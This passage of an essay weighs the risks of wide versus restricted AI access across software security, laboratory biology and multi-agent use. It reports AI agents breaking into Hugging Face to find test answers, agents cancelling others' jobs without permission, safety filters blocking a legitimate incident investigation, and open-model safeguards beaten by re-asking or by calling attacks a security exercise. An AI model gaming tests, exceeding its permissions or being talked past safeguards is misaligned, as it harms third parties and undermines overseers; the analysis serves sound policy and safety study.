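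Holders also differ in ability and intentions. Among a million holders, all of the risk might come from 1,000 people who each have a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is still 63%, but vetting that kept out 990 of those people would reduce it to 1% and leave nearly everyone else with access. Halving the number of holders at random would only reduce it to 39%. This is a strong argument for staged access if anyone can identify the dangerous people in advance.

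Finally, the table covers a single period, but risk accumulates. A risk of 1% a year adds up to 39% over 50 years. If improving defences halved that risk every year, the total would never reach 2%. A few dangerous years at the start may therefore be tolerable if defences are improving, but a small risk that never falls will eventually lead to disaster.

The damage from one successful attack also matters, as Bostrom's comparison of bombs and germs illustrates. Most computer break-ins harm one organisation, which can often restore its systems from backups, so a number of people with access that is acceptable for hacking tools might be far too many for biological ones.

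### Software

To protect people from a software flaw, someone has to find it, confirm it is real, write a fix and get the fix onto users' machines. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

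Repairs have come much more slowly where volunteers maintain the software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, and they had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Timing explains part of the delay, because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could pay to use, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code.

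The backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that on 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws listed 37,966 findings and only 217 repairs. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 repairs. VulnCheck, a security company, calls this a staggering failure.

That judgement is too harsh on the programme as a whole. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The ledger probably misses some open-source repairs too, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442. VulnCheck takes this as a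 sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could also be because Anthropic often found the flaws before attackers did.

The criticism is stronger when applied to the volunteers. When Anthropic's automatic scanner sent 34 reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine. Every report takes time to check, even if it is wrong. If a million people with an AGI each sent curl a report, its few maintainers would be no better able to fix the real flaws and might miss them.

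#### Repairs that help attackers

Fixing a flaw can reveal it to attackers. Open-source projects usually publish the changed code before users receive the update, a delay that security specialists call the patch gap. In that time, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong. Exploiting the gap used to take a lot of time and expertise.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether an open-weight model could do this. The model, GLM-5.3, was given only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing. A victim would only need to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

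The $1,000 leaves out the cost of getting started. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment to run them in, and about the same on Google's Chrome browser without success. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so their work has made similar attacks harder. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

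Having the source code makes it easier to turn a software fix into an attack, but it isn't essential. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is private. The slowest of the Windows attacks took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Anthropic's public models could also build some attacks when the company turned their safeguards off.

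These results complicate the argument that more people looking for flaws makes everyone safer. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws with the help of AI, yet an open model still broke into six later versions of its browser. Every repair gives attackers a clue that remains useful until users install the update, so finding flaws faster also produces clues faster. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, but this helps less if an AI can find the flaw from the repair alone.

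Defenders can keep a repair private until the update is ready to go out. Firefox and Chrome now send updates every week, but even that is slower than the attacks in these tests. Other organisations are slower still. Axios notes that most attacks use flaws that a company already knows about but hasn't patched. Technical staff often delay an update because they must test it first or shut down the system to install it. An AGI could do much of the testing, but a hospital may still be unable to turn off its scanners on a busy day.

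Wide access seems likely to help defenders most when one organisation writes the software, runs it and can update it within hours, as a large online service can. It currently helps attackers more when volunteers maintain the code or users update slowly. This may change if, as Anthropic expects, developers eventually catch most flaws before release, which would leave attackers with much less to find. But old equipment that nobody updates will not benefit, and people often use industrial machines for decades.

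### Laboratory biology

If AI makes attacks easier, defence is likely to keep up less well in biology than in software, because biological defences often take longer to put in place. A browser update can reach most users within days. Air filters have to be installed before an outbreak, and even if AGI designed a vaccine in hours, people could still wait months for it to be safety-tested, manufactured and delivered to clinics.

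It is less clear whether wide access helps attackers more than defenders. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model how scientists make a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models without safety filters.

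Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could plausibly range from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. Only nine people finished the sequence, too few for the trial to detect a moderate effect on completion.

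*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when people worked on a computer. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems of kinds that matter for both medicine and misuse. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with results from experts working without AI, the novices with AI did better than the experts. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

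One explanation for the contrast is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get only by doing something. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the novices' conversations with the AI from the laboratory trial and found that it had often given wrong advice. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only reason the novices failed. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into virologists. But newer models give more accurate advice, so the trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 and almost no evidence about AGI.

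In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience that beginners' lack of skill is a weak protection against misuse. Automation could weaken it further. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, supply it and deal with some breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, and nobody has shown that such a system lets a beginner do dangerous work.

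Some protections work whatever AI the attacker has. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to deter a hostile state. Keeping AGI from the public would therefore protect less against states than against lone attackers, since states could probably develop or steal it.

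The case for restricting access is stronger in biology than in software, even though the direct evidence that AI helps attackers is weaker. A single successful biological attack could kill far more people, and the defences take much longer to put in place. A government that waited for a trial to prove the danger beyond doubt might not have time to prepare.

### Marginal risk

Anyone who wants to restrict an AI model has to consider its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools allow. If a criminal can get the same instructions from a search engine, blocking a chatbot from giving them protects nobody. The laboratory trial measured one part of marginal risk by comparing people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet.

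Researchers and developers can disagree about marginal risk even when they accept the same test results, because they compare the model with different things. A developer deciding whether to release a model will probably compare it with the best one already available. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model added little. But after the tenth model, an attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was before the first.

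A comparison with a fixed date, such as the year before anyone had chatbots, would show the whole increase in attackers' abilities. But it would exaggerate the benefit of withholding one new model, since attackers could still use earlier ones. The latest available model is therefore the right baseline for a decision about one release, and a fixed date is the right baseline for a rule that covers every developer. Anthropic's comparison of Fable with other available models in June was a good argument against recalling that one product, but it does not show that the whole class of models is safe for public release.

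Trials also can't measure whether AI leads more people to attempt an attack, because researchers recruit the participants and assign their tasks. If 1,000 people a year attempted a biological attack, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success, the yearly risk of a successful attack would be about 1%. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which a trial could measure, the risk would rise to about 1.4%. If AI also led ten times as many people to decide that an attack was worth attempting, the risk would rise to about 13%.

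Any estimate of the effect of wide access should include defensive uses. If an open model helps criminals break into a hundred companies but helps a thousand others repair their systems in time, its net effect may be good. Researchers can count attacks more easily than attacks that were prevented, so such counts tend to understate the benefits. Developers who sell AI have an incentive to overstate them, since they can advertise every flaw their customers fix, and they may never hear about crimes committed with their models. Nobody yet has a reliable estimate of the net effect for any frontier model.

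### How well safeguards last in open-weight models

As AISI points out, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to screen every request, ban users or strengthen the safeguards on existing copies. Users can also often reverse any training to refuse harmful requests.

In practice they may not need to. When AISI tested two leading open models on hacking tasks, only DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, and the testers got past its refusals by asking again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

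But researchers at Epoch AI, which sells no models, had a similar experience. Ament and colleagues told GLM-5.3 that their Firefox attacks were a security exercise. The model did not refuse, and none of the companies that hosted it, including Z.ai, objected. Those companies could have screened requests on their own servers, even if people running the model at home could avoid such checks, so the weak safeguards were partly a choice.

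Low prices make the problem worse. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, but an estimated $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, so even a weaker model might succeed more often for the same money.

Developers could train a model without dangerous knowledge, as the Arc Institute tried to do with Evo 2. This is probably the most promising approach for biology, where some dangerous knowledge is specialised enough to leave out. It would work less well for hacking, because writing and repairing programs well requires most of the knowledge needed to break them. In either field, users could probably restore the missing knowledge, as Nielsen warned about Evo 2.

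Stopping attacks that use an open-weight AGI would therefore depend mostly on defences outside the model, such as software updates, checks on orders for dangerous materials, and the police. Governments that want to permit open weights have good reason to pay for these defences before an open AGI appears. AISI thinks a combination of measures in training, auditing and access could still reduce the risk meaningfully, although none guarantees safety.

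### Harm that nobody intends

More developers also mean more mistakes, especially if competition pushes them to release systems before testing them adequately, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) warns. If each AGI developer has a 2% chance of building a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one of ten developers does so is 18%. If cutting corners to compete doubles each developer's chance to 4%, the combined chance rises to 34%.

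These numbers describe developers, not users. If a billion people rent one model, it has many more opportunities to do harm, but it is no more likely to be misaligned. Open weights increase the number of distinct systems, since thousands of people could retrain the same AGI in different ways, and some would do it carelessly. A single secret project would have fewer people who could make a fatal mistake, but it would also lack the billion users, who would notice many faults that a small group might miss.

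An AI can harm the public without being released to it. In an incident that became public in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI staff were testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to the tests, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Nobody had told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. Keeping AI inside a few companies would not prevent such accidents, but it would limit the number of places where they could start.

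#### When everyone has their own agent

Agents can also get in one another's way while each tries to help its user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each person a separate agent with giving everyone a single shared agent. It tested up to five AI models in 77 scenarios where people had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message one another.

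| What people shared | What the score measures | Separate agents | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for releasing software | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% |

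When the agents arranged group meals and trips, they met one person's special request about half as often as the single agent did. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it.

Larger teams had other problems. With the computing budget, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5's agents took any action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Some models' agents also cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission, four to seven times per run on average, though Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so an agent that respected everyone's wishes was not always best for the group.

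Paliskara and colleagues found that simple rules often closed the gap. When they told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish booking before ending the call, Opus 5's score rose to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. For group orders, 73% of the failed runs succeeded when a check made an agent read its messages before paying, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them.

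These were mostly everyday failures, such as a missed appointment or the wrong meal, and future agents may coordinate better. The single agent also had no owner with interests of its own, an advantage it would often lack in the real world. A landlord's company could run one agent that served all its tenants efficiently and still favoured the landlord. The experiments therefore support common rules for shared systems more than giving everyone the same agent. A clinic can set such rules for its own calendar, but nobody is in a position to set them for millions of agents that trade, bargain and compete across the internet.

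### When restrictions disarm defenders

The break-in at Hugging Face is also the best evidence for the opposite worry, that restricting access hinders defenders. The attacking agents had come from inside an American developer. To understand what they had done, Hugging Face's staff needed to show an AI the malicious code, but safety filters on leading American models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports.

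After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access programme, which gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models, according to TechRadar. That is a reasonable answer for Hugging Face, but a small company that has never heard of such programmes is unlikely to apply before it needs one. To protect such companies, vetting would have to be quick enough to give a firm access during an emergency, or broad enough to cover most firms in advance.

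Open models already help both attackers and defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. In the same week, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. That attacker could keep a copy of the models even if law-abiding companies lost access to them.

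This reply is strong for software because almost every organisation has computers to defend, and defending them takes much the same skills as attacking them. Restricting access for years would leave most organisations with weaker tools than criminals could download, but a restriction of a few months can still help if maintainers of important software use the time to fix flaws and get the fixes to users. The unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger suggest that many maintainers need money and staff more than another way to find flaws.

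In biology, far fewer people need the most dangerous abilities in order to defend themselves. A family can protect itself with a vaccine or an air filter without knowing how to make a virus. The scientists who develop vaccines do need powerful models, and software filters that redirect their requests to an older model may slow research that would save lives. But they work for a limited number of universities, companies and public agencies, which a regulator could vet much more easily than every business that owns a computer.
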